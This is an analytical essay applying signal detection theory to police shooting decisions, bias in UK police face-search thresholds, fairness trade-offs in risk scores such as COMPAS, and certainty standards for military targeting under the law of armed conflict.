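The researchers had expected the "armed" warning to move the starting point toward "shoot", but it moved slightly away from it. The warning instead affected how players read the object. Evidence for shooting built up faster when the man held a gun, and evidence against shooting built up more slowly when he held something harmless. Several officers and students said they had tried to ignore the warnings. The researchers suspect that the warning changed the question players were answering from "what is he holding?" to "is that a gun?" If so, telling officers to disregard a doubtful tip won't help much.

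### When the report is wrong

In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, the criminologist Paul Taylor tested how false reports affected 306 working officers. Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* gives the design. Each officer stood in a firearms simulator and heard that a white man was walking around a house and peering in the windows. About a third heard nothing more, another third heard an update that he appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone. Each officer then saw a man with his hands in his jacket, who quickly pulled out a phone or a handgun and pointed it at the officer.

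| Update | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| "Holding a gun" | 62% |
| None | 28% |
| "Talking on a cell phone" | 6% |

With about 50 officers in each group, these gaps are too large to be chance. Every officer who faced the handgun fired, whatever the update, so the false report of a phone caused no misses. But Taylor noticed that officers who had heard that report fired much later, which could be fatal on the street. Each officer made only one decision, about one man who made an aggressive movement, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to other encounters.

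In a smaller test, Potts, Hawken and colleagues (2022, *Virtual reality for law enforcement training*) used headsets to put 77 volunteers at a policing conference through similar calls, and the advance message made no significant difference. About half of the volunteers did not work in law enforcement, and the full sample was small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Errors can enter a report before it reaches the dispatcher. Gillooly (2019), who worked as a 911 call-taker, recalls hesitating over a call about someone with a gun in his waistband. Her trainer told her to hurry up and enter it as "man with gun", and within seconds the dispatcher had sent seven police cars. Gillooly (2020) recommends training call-takers to preserve a caller's uncertainty. Officers also tend to keep the label they are given. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) cites her finding that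 officers were about 42 percentage points likelier to rate certain calls as high priority at the scene if the dispatch center had done so. Some of that gap may exist because call-takers are often right.

The largest simulator experiment suggests that the whole situation matters more than the suspect's race. In *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues had 659 Milwaukee officers respond to filmed encounters that ranged from a minor traffic stop to the arrest of an armed robbery suspect. The type of encounter and the suspect's behavior had the largest effects, by changing the officers' initial readiness to shoot. Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones only when the suspects were not antagonistic, which fits the idea that race has little added effect when there is already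 a strong sign of danger. But the researchers think that differences in the suspects' behavior within particular scenarios may explain part of the race effect. Each type of encounter also had its own dispatch information, setting and story, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the dispatch information.

### Stress and fatigue

Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 studies that tracked people's eyes during use-of-force decisions. They concluded that stress may make officers expect a threat and look less steadily at what is in front of them, which can lead to "shooting before seeing". The evidence is thin, as two of the Dutch experiments that compared the same officers under low and high anxiety had 7 and 36 participants.

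Fear can make people less likely to act by mistake. Harman and colleagues describe a laboratory task in which people had to press a button for some signals but not others, and they made fewer mistaken presses under threat of an electric shock. The same review links a heavy load on working memory to shooting more unarmed targets, and lack of sleep to lower accuracy. Fear and fatigue may therefore affect d′ as well as the criterion, and they don't necessarily shift the criterion toward shooting.

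Training may help officers avoid settling too soon on one interpretation of a scene. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) describes a trial with 2,070 Chicago officers, some of whom were taught to consider other explanations for what they saw. UChicago News' *Unique program uses behavioral science to help train police* reports that trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less and made 23% fewer discretionary arrests. These figures don't cover shootings.

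### The same image with and without a report

Using context can be correct. Suppose an operator requires a 90% probability that a man is armed before striking, and d′ is 2, as in the running example. A man's image scores 2.2, a score 11 times as likely for an armed man as for an unarmed one.

1. If 5% of the men in this place are armed, the odds before the image are 1 to 19. The image raises them to 11 to 19, a probability of 37%, and the operator holds fire.
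2. If somebody has reported a man with a gun, and the operator takes this to raise the probability from 5% to 50%, the odds before the image are even. The same image raises them to 11 to 1, or 92%, and the operator strikes.

The phone report lowers the threshold on the score scale from about 3.6 to 2.1. This raises an unarmed man's chance of reaching it from about 0.02% to 1.8%, making him roughly a hundred times more likely to be struck.

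The second calculation is right only if a report of a gun is 19 times as likely when the man is armed as when he isn't, which is the factor needed to raise the probability from 5% to 50%. The warnings in the Johnson experiments were only 3 times as likely when the person was armed. With a factor of 3, the final probability is about 63%, and the operator should hold fire. If the report is a day old or concerns a different man, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 37%. The same is true if the caller and the camera have both mistaken the same shovel for a rifle, because the report then adds nothing to the image.

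The case is harder when nobody has called and the operator starts from 50% because half the men in the district really are armed. The earlier objection applies here too, since an unarmed man there bears added risk only because he lives near fighters. A defender of this prior could answer that every prior concerns a group, even if the group is "men whom callers describe as armed". But a report concerns this man's own conduct and can be checked and withdrawn, while he has no way to rebut a prior based on where he lives. In a segregated city, district also correlates strongly with race, so an operator who never considers race could still apply a lower threshold to one racial group.

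### What carries over to machines

A developer can build context into a classifier by combining the image score with a prior for the location or an entry on a watch list. The developer can also train the model on whole scenes, so that the same object scores higher in front of a ruined building, much as the classifier described earlier took any animal in snow for a wolf. Either method can influence the score as a dispatch call influences an officer's decision. An operator who sees only a final figure of 92% can't tell how much of it came from the image. If the operator has also heard the report that raised the score, they may raise their own estimate again and so count the report twice.

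Correctly programmed software would also shift its criterion as far as a report justified, whereas the officers shifted theirs less than a third of the justified distance. The full shift would produce fewer errors overall if the reports were as reliable as the developer assumed, but it would put an unarmed man at greater risk when a caller had wrongly described him as armed.

Fear and fatigue don't affect the software. It gives the same inputs the same score at the end of a twelve-hour shift, and the threshold stays where someone set it. A tight deadline may leave the software fewer video frames, which lowers d′ but doesn't move the threshold. But fear can still affect the people who set the threshold. If a commander lowers it after an ambush, the software will apply the lower threshold to everyone it classifies until someone raises it.

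## What makes a threshold biased between groups

Using one threshold for everyone prevents the bias that researchers look for in the shooter task, a lower threshold for shooting Black men than white men. It doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because scores may behave differently in different groups. People who call a threshold biased may mean any of three problems.

1. Separate thresholds: the decider demands a lower score before treating members of one group as targets.
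2. Unequal error rates: everyone faces the same threshold, but the system flags a larger share of non-targets, or misses a larger share of targets, in one group.
3. Unequal meaning: the same score goes with a different probability of being a target in different groups.

A system can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose a camera handles dark skin badly, so the classifier in the running example adds 0.27 to the score of every man in one group, armed or not. With a threshold of 1 for everybody, the error rates are as unequal as they were for the operator who saw every Black man as more threatening by that amount. A developer trying to treat the groups alike can make the error rates equal by raising that group's threshold to 1.27, which gives the system separate thresholds.

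Now suppose the camera works equally well for everyone, and one threshold gives an 80% hit rate and a 5% false positive rate in two groups of 1,000 people. Group A contains 400 targets and group B contains 100. In group A, the system flags 320 targets and 30 non-targets, so its precision is 91%. In group B, it flags 80 targets and 45 non-targets, so its precision is 64%. With the same threshold and error rates, more than a third of the people flagged in group B are non-targets, compared with less than a tenth in group A.

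The developer could correct this by raising group B's threshold, but how far depends on what should be equal between the groups. The table assumes bell-curve scores, which at these error rates gives a d′ of about 2.5. Its last column is the probability that a person scoring exactly at the threshold is a target.

| Setting | Hit rate | False positive rate | Precision | Probability at the threshold |
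|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 5% | 91% | 64% |
| Group B, same score as A | 80% | 5% | 64% | 23% |
| Group B, same probability as A | 55% | 0.9% | 87% | 64% |
| Group B, same precision as A | 46% | 0.5% | 91% | 76% |

Each setting for group B matches group A in some columns but not in others. Whether the system has "separate thresholds" also depends on the scale. The threshold in the third row differs from group A's on the score scale but equals it on the probability scale.

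### The incompatibility results

This conflict became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica studied COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. It had rated 28% of the Black defendants who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 48% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both races. ProPublica's data support this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended.

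The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in 2017, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, why both sides could be right. Her result is a rearrangement of the formula for precision. With b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false positive rate,

F = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × H

If two groups have the same precision and the same hit rate, only b / (1 − b), the odds that a member of the group is a target, can differ on the right side of the equation. So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. In the example, a precision of 91% and a hit rate of 80% in both groups would require a false positive rate of 5% in group A and 0.8% in group B. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, according to the records. Equal precision and equal hit rates would have required a false positive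 rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual rate was about 1.9 times as high.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of targets is the same in each group, and the average score of non-targets is the same in each group.

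1. Let y be the average score of targets and x the average score of non-targets, and suppose that both are the same in every group.
2. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so by + (1 − b)x = b.
3. Rearranging gives x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b).
4. The left side is the same for every group, so the right side must be too, and the base rates must be equal.
5. The exception is a classifier that gives every target a score of 1 and every non-target a score of 0. Then both sides of the equation before rearranging are equal whatever the base rate.

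If targets in both groups have an average score of 0.7, calibration requires non-targets to average 0.2 in group A and about 0.03 in group B. Innocent members of group A therefore score six times as high on average as innocent members of group B, and moving the threshold can't change that. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

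Both results follow from arithmetic, so they apply to a panel of human judges as much as to software. But they show only that some inequality is unavoidable when base rates differ. They don't justify any particular gap, and a badly built system can be worse for one group on every measure.

### Calibrated scores and one threshold

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued that unequal error rates are a poor test of discrimination. They held that a decider should estimate each person's probability as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everybody. The reason is that different thresholds imply different weights for the same error. In the example, equalizing error rates requires a threshold of 64% for group A and 23% for group B. The first implies that a false positive is 1.8 times as bad as a miss, and the second that it is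 only 0.3 times as bad. The decider would be counting a wrong done to an innocent member of group B as one-sixth as serious as the same wrong in group A.

They also argued that an error rate depends on both the standard the decider applies and the spread of probabilities in the group. If many innocent members of a group have evidence against them that falls near the threshold, that group will have more false positives even when everyone is held to the same standard. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

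Under their rule, innocent people are more likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with more targets. In the example, an innocent member of group A has a 5% chance of being flagged, against 0.9% for an innocent member of group B. The objection about men who live near fighters applies here too. Corbett-Davies and Goel can reply, correctly, that two people with the same evidence against them get the same treatment, but part of the "evidence" against the person in group A is the conduct of others.

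Calibration is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose that 60% of group C are targets, and that the classifier ignores their images and scores everyone in the group 0.6. Those scores are perfectly calibrated. With the threshold at 0.5, the system flags everyone in group C, including the 40% who are not targets, while it scores everyone else from their images. A developer could do this deliberately by leaving out information that would distinguish targets from non-targets in one group. Checking for this requires measuring d′ separately in each group.

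The standard also requires accurate ground truth, because a force that records the unarmed men it kills as combatants can calibrate its scores perfectly to false records.

### Face searches on the Police National Database

British police forces share the Police National Database, a collection of about 19 million custody photographs, and search it roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software. An officer submits a probe, which is a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, a phone or social media, and an algorithm made by Cognitec returns the custody photographs that resemble it most. The threshold is the lowest similarity score at which the algorithm returns a photograph.

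In a face search, the "target" case is a search for somebody whose photograph is in the database. A hit occurs when the search returns that photograph, and a false positive occurs when a search for somebody who isn't in the database returns at least one person. A false positive puts the people whose custody photographs come back at risk, not the unknown person in the probe image. The people returned usually belong to the same ethnic group and gender as the person in the probe image.

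The government commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which described it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 people, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest under-18 volunteers from the Police Cadets. They posed for custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. The testers searched for them in a collection of about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each gender in each of three ethnic groups. The collection included a reference photograph of the person in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

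With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But such a search always returns somebody, so every search for a person outside the collection produces a false positive. The threshold controls how often these false positives occur.

| Threshold | Hits, Asian | Hits, Black | Hits, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, white |
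|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, hit rates were almost equal across groups, but false positive rates differed widely. Black women had the highest, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false positives in every group but made the miss rates unequal, at 13% for Black subjects, 9% for white subjects and 2% for Asian subjects.

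This system applies the same threshold to everyone, but its error rates clearly differ between groups, and a match is stronger evidence for some groups than for others. Suppose that one search in ten is for a person who is in the collection. At a threshold of 0.8, when a search for a white person returns a match, the person being searched for is in the collection more than 99% of the time. The figure is 73% for Asian people, 67% for Black people and 53% for Black women. An officer who has learned from white suspects that a match is nearly always worth following up would be wrong about half the time with Black women.

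If the scores are normally distributed, signal detection theory gives a d′ at the 0.8 threshold of about 5.6 for white subjects, 4.3 for Asian subjects and 4.0 for Black subjects, so the algorithm is worse at telling Black people apart than white people. If it only gave Black subjects higher scores overall, they would have had more hits than white subjects at 0.9, but they had fewer. Asian subjects did have more hits at 0.9, so part of their gap is a shift in scores that a different threshold could correct.

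#### How far the figures carry over

The 9.9% for Black women comes from only 60 women, and the laboratory's standard error implies a true rate of about 5% to 15%. The rate for white women is based on about one false match in 800 searches. The gap is therefore beyond reasonable doubt, but the widely quoted ratio of almost 100 to 1 is imprecise.

The size and mix of the collection also matter. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test collection, which gives a search many more chances to find a lookalike, and it contains far more white men than Black women. If it has the same mix as the police arrests from 2020 to 2022 that the laboratory cites, it would hold about six times as many Black women as the test collection and 84 times as many white women. If false matches also come only from a person's own ethnic group and gender, the false positive rate at a threshold of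 0.8 would be roughly 50% for Black women and 8% for white women. The ratio between the two rates would fall to about six, but both would be much higher than in the test.

The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top match if the probes had the same demographic mix as those arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, 29% would be white men and 9% Black women. It concluded that the mix of people the police search for can affect these shares more than bias in the algorithm does. That is correct for the totals, but a Black woman with a custody photograph would care more about her own risk. Black women account for only 1% of the arrests, so their share of the wrong results would be nine times their share of the probes. White men account for 69% of the arrests, so their share of the wrong results would be less than half their share of the probes.

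### The threshold that police chiefs raised and then lowered

The Home Office had evidence of bias before the laboratory's report of October 2025. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from an earlier review by the laboratory that wrong matches were more likely when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to raise the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month.

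Forces had complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. The council accepted that the change had significantly reduced bias by race, age and gender, but wrote that it had badly damaged operational effectiveness and that "a once effective tactic" was now giving results of little benefit. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police time.

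The fall from 56% to 14% does not settle the argument, because a potential match can be a hit or a false positive. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 still found 92% of the people who were in the collection. If the raised threshold was no higher than 0.9, and police images were as clear as the test images, then at least 41 of the 56 searches in every hundred that used to return a potential match returned only the wrong people. In that case, forces would have lost very few real leads by raising the threshold.

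The lost leads may instead have been real. The test photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a blurred still from a security camera will score lower against the right person's portrait. A threshold that loses 8% of hits in the laboratory could lose most of them on the street. Wilding and Boffey do not report how many of the lost leads had ever led police to the right person, a figure that would show which explanation is closer.

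#### The case for the lower threshold

Police defend the low threshold on the grounds that a false positive does little harm. The Home Office says that search results are intelligence, not evidence, that a trained operator and then an investigating officer compare the faces, and that nobody acts on a match alone. If a wrong match takes two people a few minutes to check and a miss leaves a rapist unidentified, the wrong match does far less harm and a low threshold is right. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents.

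That argument depends on the human checks working. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a wrong match. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators hadn't known the results were only intelligence. Even if the checks were perfect, officers would still scrutinise innocent Black women disproportionately, because the algorithm puts them forward as possible matches far more often than their numbers justify.

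The secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend than the threshold itself. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which setting is in use. The Home Office does say that the algorithm finds the true match in over 99% of searches at that setting. The laboratory measured 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the setting is probably about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office describes these differences as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the data protection regulator, said in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

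### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same photographs. In the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest score for a false one was 3,051. (Idemia's scale is unrelated to Cognitec's.) Any threshold between those numbers gives a hit rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for every group. This is an exception in the proof by Kleinberg and his co-authors, because a classifier that makes no errors has the same error rates for every group.

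Differences between groups reappear outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 5% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory found a statistically significant difference by age at that setting, but not by race. At 7,727, the hit rate was 95% overall, 97.4% for Asian subjects, 95.2% for white subjects and 92.5% for Black subjects, and the differences between those groups were significant. The new algorithm seems to have a milder form of the same weakness, and it is accurate enough that a well-chosen threshold hides the weakness completely on clear photographs.

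Police images are often worse than the test photographs, and the real database is far larger. Blur lowers the scores of true matches, and a larger database raises the highest score any wrong person gets. Both narrow the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 and could close it. The test found no false matches among 60 Black women, but with so few people tested, the true share of Black women who would draw one could still be as high as 5%.

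In December 2025, the Home Office planned to begin operational testing early in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, 2026, said that forces could roll out the algorithm "from next year" and called it proven to be without bias. That claim is stronger than the test supports. The laboratory found no bias within a range of thresholds, on good photographs, and a force that sets the threshold outside that range will bring back the differences between groups. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test leaves that choice with the police. The recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence, and the police can consider later changes to them "as a matter of operational policy".

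### Would a new watchdog set the threshold?

No single law currently governs police face searches in England and Wales. Forces work under a mix of data protection, human rights and equality law, including a duty on public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, ages and genders. In the Home Office's consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government said it intends to use a Police Reform Bill to introduce a statutory framework for face recognition and similar technologies, and an independent oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards.

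Under the November announcement, the watchdog will advise on standards, scrutinize forces and make recommendations to ministers, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The announcement does not give it the power to set match thresholds. The government will write the code of practice in consultation with the watchdog. The law will also require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

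The government's earlier proposal, in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which opened in December 2025, went further. It would have the oversight body set rules against bias, which could include requirements for testing or rules about how forces operate the technology, perhaps in a code that Parliament approves. A rule about operation could specify a threshold or a maximum difference between groups. The consultation also mentions sharing the burden of "threshold setting" between Parliament, ministers, oversight bodies and the police, but there the phrase refers to how serious a case must be to justify using the technology at all.

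The question is open, and a binding threshold would most likely come through the code of practice. William Webster, the commissioner who currently oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan but asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge and who would judge whether a technology is effective and acceptable. He said in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that he was waiting for the details in the bill. He also asked whether the oversight body would have enough resources and expertise, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

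A requirement to test for bias doesn't limit where the threshold can be set. The police chiefs had a bias test in September 2024, raised the threshold in response, and reversed the increase a month later when it became inconvenient. Under the announced plan, a watchdog could object to such a reversal, but could compel a force to undo it only if the code contained a standard that the lower threshold broke.

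### Should each group have its own threshold?

The laboratory's figures reasonably support separate thresholds. Suppose a force counts a false match as nine times as bad as a miss and runs equal numbers of searches for people who are and aren't in the collection. The table gives the weighted total of errors in 100 searches of each kind.

| Threshold | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 89.7 | 1.2 |
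| 0.85 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

The best separate thresholds are 0.9 for Black women and 0.8 for white men, with a combined weighted error of 11.1, compared with 15.8 for the best single threshold, 0.85. Separate thresholds correct for the fact that a score of 0.8 is strong evidence against a white man but weak evidence against a Black woman. They don't express a lower regard for anyone, because the force gives the two kinds of error the same relative weight for everybody.

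Corbett-Davies and Goel would accept this kind of separate threshold because it holds each group to the same standard on the probability scale. They pointed out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores gender overstates the risk that women will reoffend. They object to using different probability thresholds for different groups, which a force would need to do to get equal error rates when base rates differ.

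Separate thresholds are hard to apply, though. The software or an officer has to assign each face to a group, and some faces will be put in the wrong one. In the laboratory's test, 24 of the 401 people were of mixed or other ethnicity, and the laboratory left them out of its results by ethnicity. In a war, groups might be defined by dress or apparent age, and an enemy who learned that the threshold was higher for one group would have a reason to look like a member of it.

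Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't make the algorithm better at recognizing the faces it handles badly. At 0.9, it misses 10% of Black women who are in the collection, while at 0.8 it misses 1.2% of white men. Police also use face searches to identify missing people and the dead, so a higher threshold for Black women would mean fewer were wrongly suspected but would leave more missing Black women unidentified. A rule that names race also invites legal challenge, since British equality law rarely allows treating people less favorably because of their race. A white man who came under suspicion at 0.82 could argue that a Black man with the same score would not have.

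Adjusting thresholds to match base rates can also create a feedback loop. Arrest records, like strike records, can inflate a group's base rate, which lowers the group's threshold and leads to more arrests. Adjusting for how accurately the software recognizes each group's faces avoids this loop, because testers measure accuracy on photographs of people whose identity they already know. Separate thresholds are therefore easiest to justify when they correct a measured fault in the scores, and hardest when they rest on a belief about how many members of a group are dangerous.

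Better software would remove the need for most of this. Until a force has it, raising the threshold for everyone is simpler than setting separate thresholds, and on the laboratory's figures a single threshold of 0.85 gets most of the same benefit. The case for a higher threshold is stronger when a match leads to more serious action. If a match only shows an operator a photograph, the lost leads may matter more than the false matches. If it leads armed officers to stop somebody, or a drone to follow and strike, the equal protection from false positives at 0.9 is worth a great deal, even though the algorithm then misses 17% of Black men and 10% of white men.

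## How certain an attacker must be under law and ethics

A police force can lower a match threshold as a matter of policy, but an army choosing whom to strike must also obey the law of armed conflict. The most relevant treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, drafted between 1974 and 1977. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three must still attack only fighters and military objects, because that basic duty is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty.

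### The rule of doubt and the duty to verify

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. The legal website Lawfare explains that the drafters chose "considered" rather than "presumed" for people to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war.

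Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not a civilian or a civilian object. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Algeria declared when joining the treaty that feasibility depends on the information and means available at the time.

In terms of signal detection theory, the rule of doubt concerns the threshold, because it governs what an attacker may do when doubt remains. The duty to verify concerns discriminability, because a second camera or a longer look makes it easier to tell fighters from civilians.

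### Why the treaty has no number

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, recount how the drafters did not settle how certain an attacker must be. Australia proposed that a person whose status was in doubt be presumed a civilian until shown otherwise. Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption end once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference adopted neither version. Some delegates also wanted an exception for buildings near the front line, where a wrong presumption could get soldiers killed, but the final text has none.

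Lawyers agree that an attacker may not act on speculation and need not eliminate all doubt, but nobody has set a single figure for the certainty required between those extremes. Guidance published in 2009 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, explains why. Attackers need as much certainty as they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, which depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to their own forces or to protected people. A figure strict enough for a planner with a week to decide would be impossible for a soldier under fire to meet.

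### National readings

The British military manual requires more doubt than the treaty's wording suggests before a commander must treat a person as a civilian. There must be "substantial doubt", and the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss point out that, because of these exceptions, whether a doubt is substantial depends partly on military considerations. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine contained a presumption of civilian status for objects but not for persons.

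In 2023 the United States changed its position on whether attackers must presume that people are civilians. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption, arguing that it might require more certainty than war allows and that fighters might exploit it by hiding among civilians. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also rules out targeting a man merely because he is of military age.

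In Articles of War's *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023), the Army lawyer Michael Meier argues that the revision corrects an error and matches what American forces already did. By contrast, *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the change well-intended but likely to endanger both groups. The new wording is less demanding than either side's tone suggests, because a presumption determines what a commander must do when there is no evidence, not how much evidence is enough to overcome it. The word "indicates" could mean 55% or 95% certainty. When it announced the update, the Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments.

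The phrase "reasonable certainty" is more common in practice. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification" of a target, which their rules defined as a reasonable certainty that it was a legitimate military target. Israel stated that it applied the same standard in Gaza in 2014. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* quotes John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, who objects that the phrase sounds like a fixed amount of proof when the law requires only what is reasonable in the situation. For a senior commander with ample intelligence and time, what is reasonable may come close to certainty.

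### American strike policy and the position in 2026

"Near certainty" is a policy standard that presidents can change at will. For strikes outside active war zones, the White House's *Presidential Policy Guidance* (2013) required near certainty, except in extraordinary circumstances, that the person was the lawful target and was at the place to be struck. The Obama administration also required near certainty that no noncombatant would be hurt. The Trump administration replaced the guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). The released text keeps "near certainty" for noncombatants, but censors blacked out the standard for the target's presence, which press accounts gave as "reasonable certainty". President Biden tightened the rules in October 2022. According to Kokotakis (2023), strikes on suspected militants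 outside conventional war zones then needed the president's permission and near certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on January 30, 2025, and restored the 2017 rules, which were still the policy framework when the White House published its *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). A month after the change, CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a directive loosening limits on commanders, and that the new policy widened the range of people they could target.

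How strict the 2017 rules are depends on what "near certainty" covers. According to the legal analysis in Just Security, a commander can't be nearly certain that no civilian will die without being nearly certain that the target is not a civilian. On that reading, the standard limits misidentification as well as harm to bystanders. If it covers only bystanders, the published text contains no standard for deciding that a person is a terrorist. Agencies may also propose variations from the rules, so officials can truthfully say a strike followed the policy without revealing that they had relaxed its default standard. The rules cover only counterterrorism operations. In wars against other states, the law of armed conflict and the rules for each operation apply.

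Other changes affect the duty to verify. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports in *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* that Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished the "civilian environment teams" meant to limit harm to civilians. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that by August the criticism might lead to a partial restoration. If feasibility depends on the available means, a government that cuts the staff who check targets can lower the certainty its commanders must reach without changing its rules. A court could hold that a state may not excuse itself this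 way, but the treaty's wording leaves room for the argument.

Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among some military lawyers to read the law more narrowly in preparation for large-scale war, giving more weight to speed and commanders' discretion and less to extensive norms of civilian protection.

### Certainty and the value of the target

Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, argue that no single threshold can be right because the whole law of targeting balances military necessity against humanity. An attacker may lawfully expect more civilian deaths when the military advantage is greater. They conclude that an attacker may also accept more doubt about a target's identity when the target is worth more. They express this as a comparison:

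value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of that harm

They split the left-hand probability into three parts: the attacker has identified the target correctly (p), the attack kills or destroys it, and its loss has the desired effect (N). The right-hand probability is the chance of misidentification (1 − p) multiplied by the chance that the attack kills. If a fighter and a civilian are equally likely to die when struck, that chance cancels out. Writing V for the value of the effect and H for the harm of killing a civilian, the attack passes the test when

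p > H / (H + N × V)

This is the cost-ratio rule again, with H as the harm from a false positive and N × V as the loss from a miss. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as losing the chance to kill an ordinary fighter, the threshold for that fighter is 90%. If killing a leader is worth as much as killing eighteen ordinary fighters, the threshold for the leader falls to 33%.

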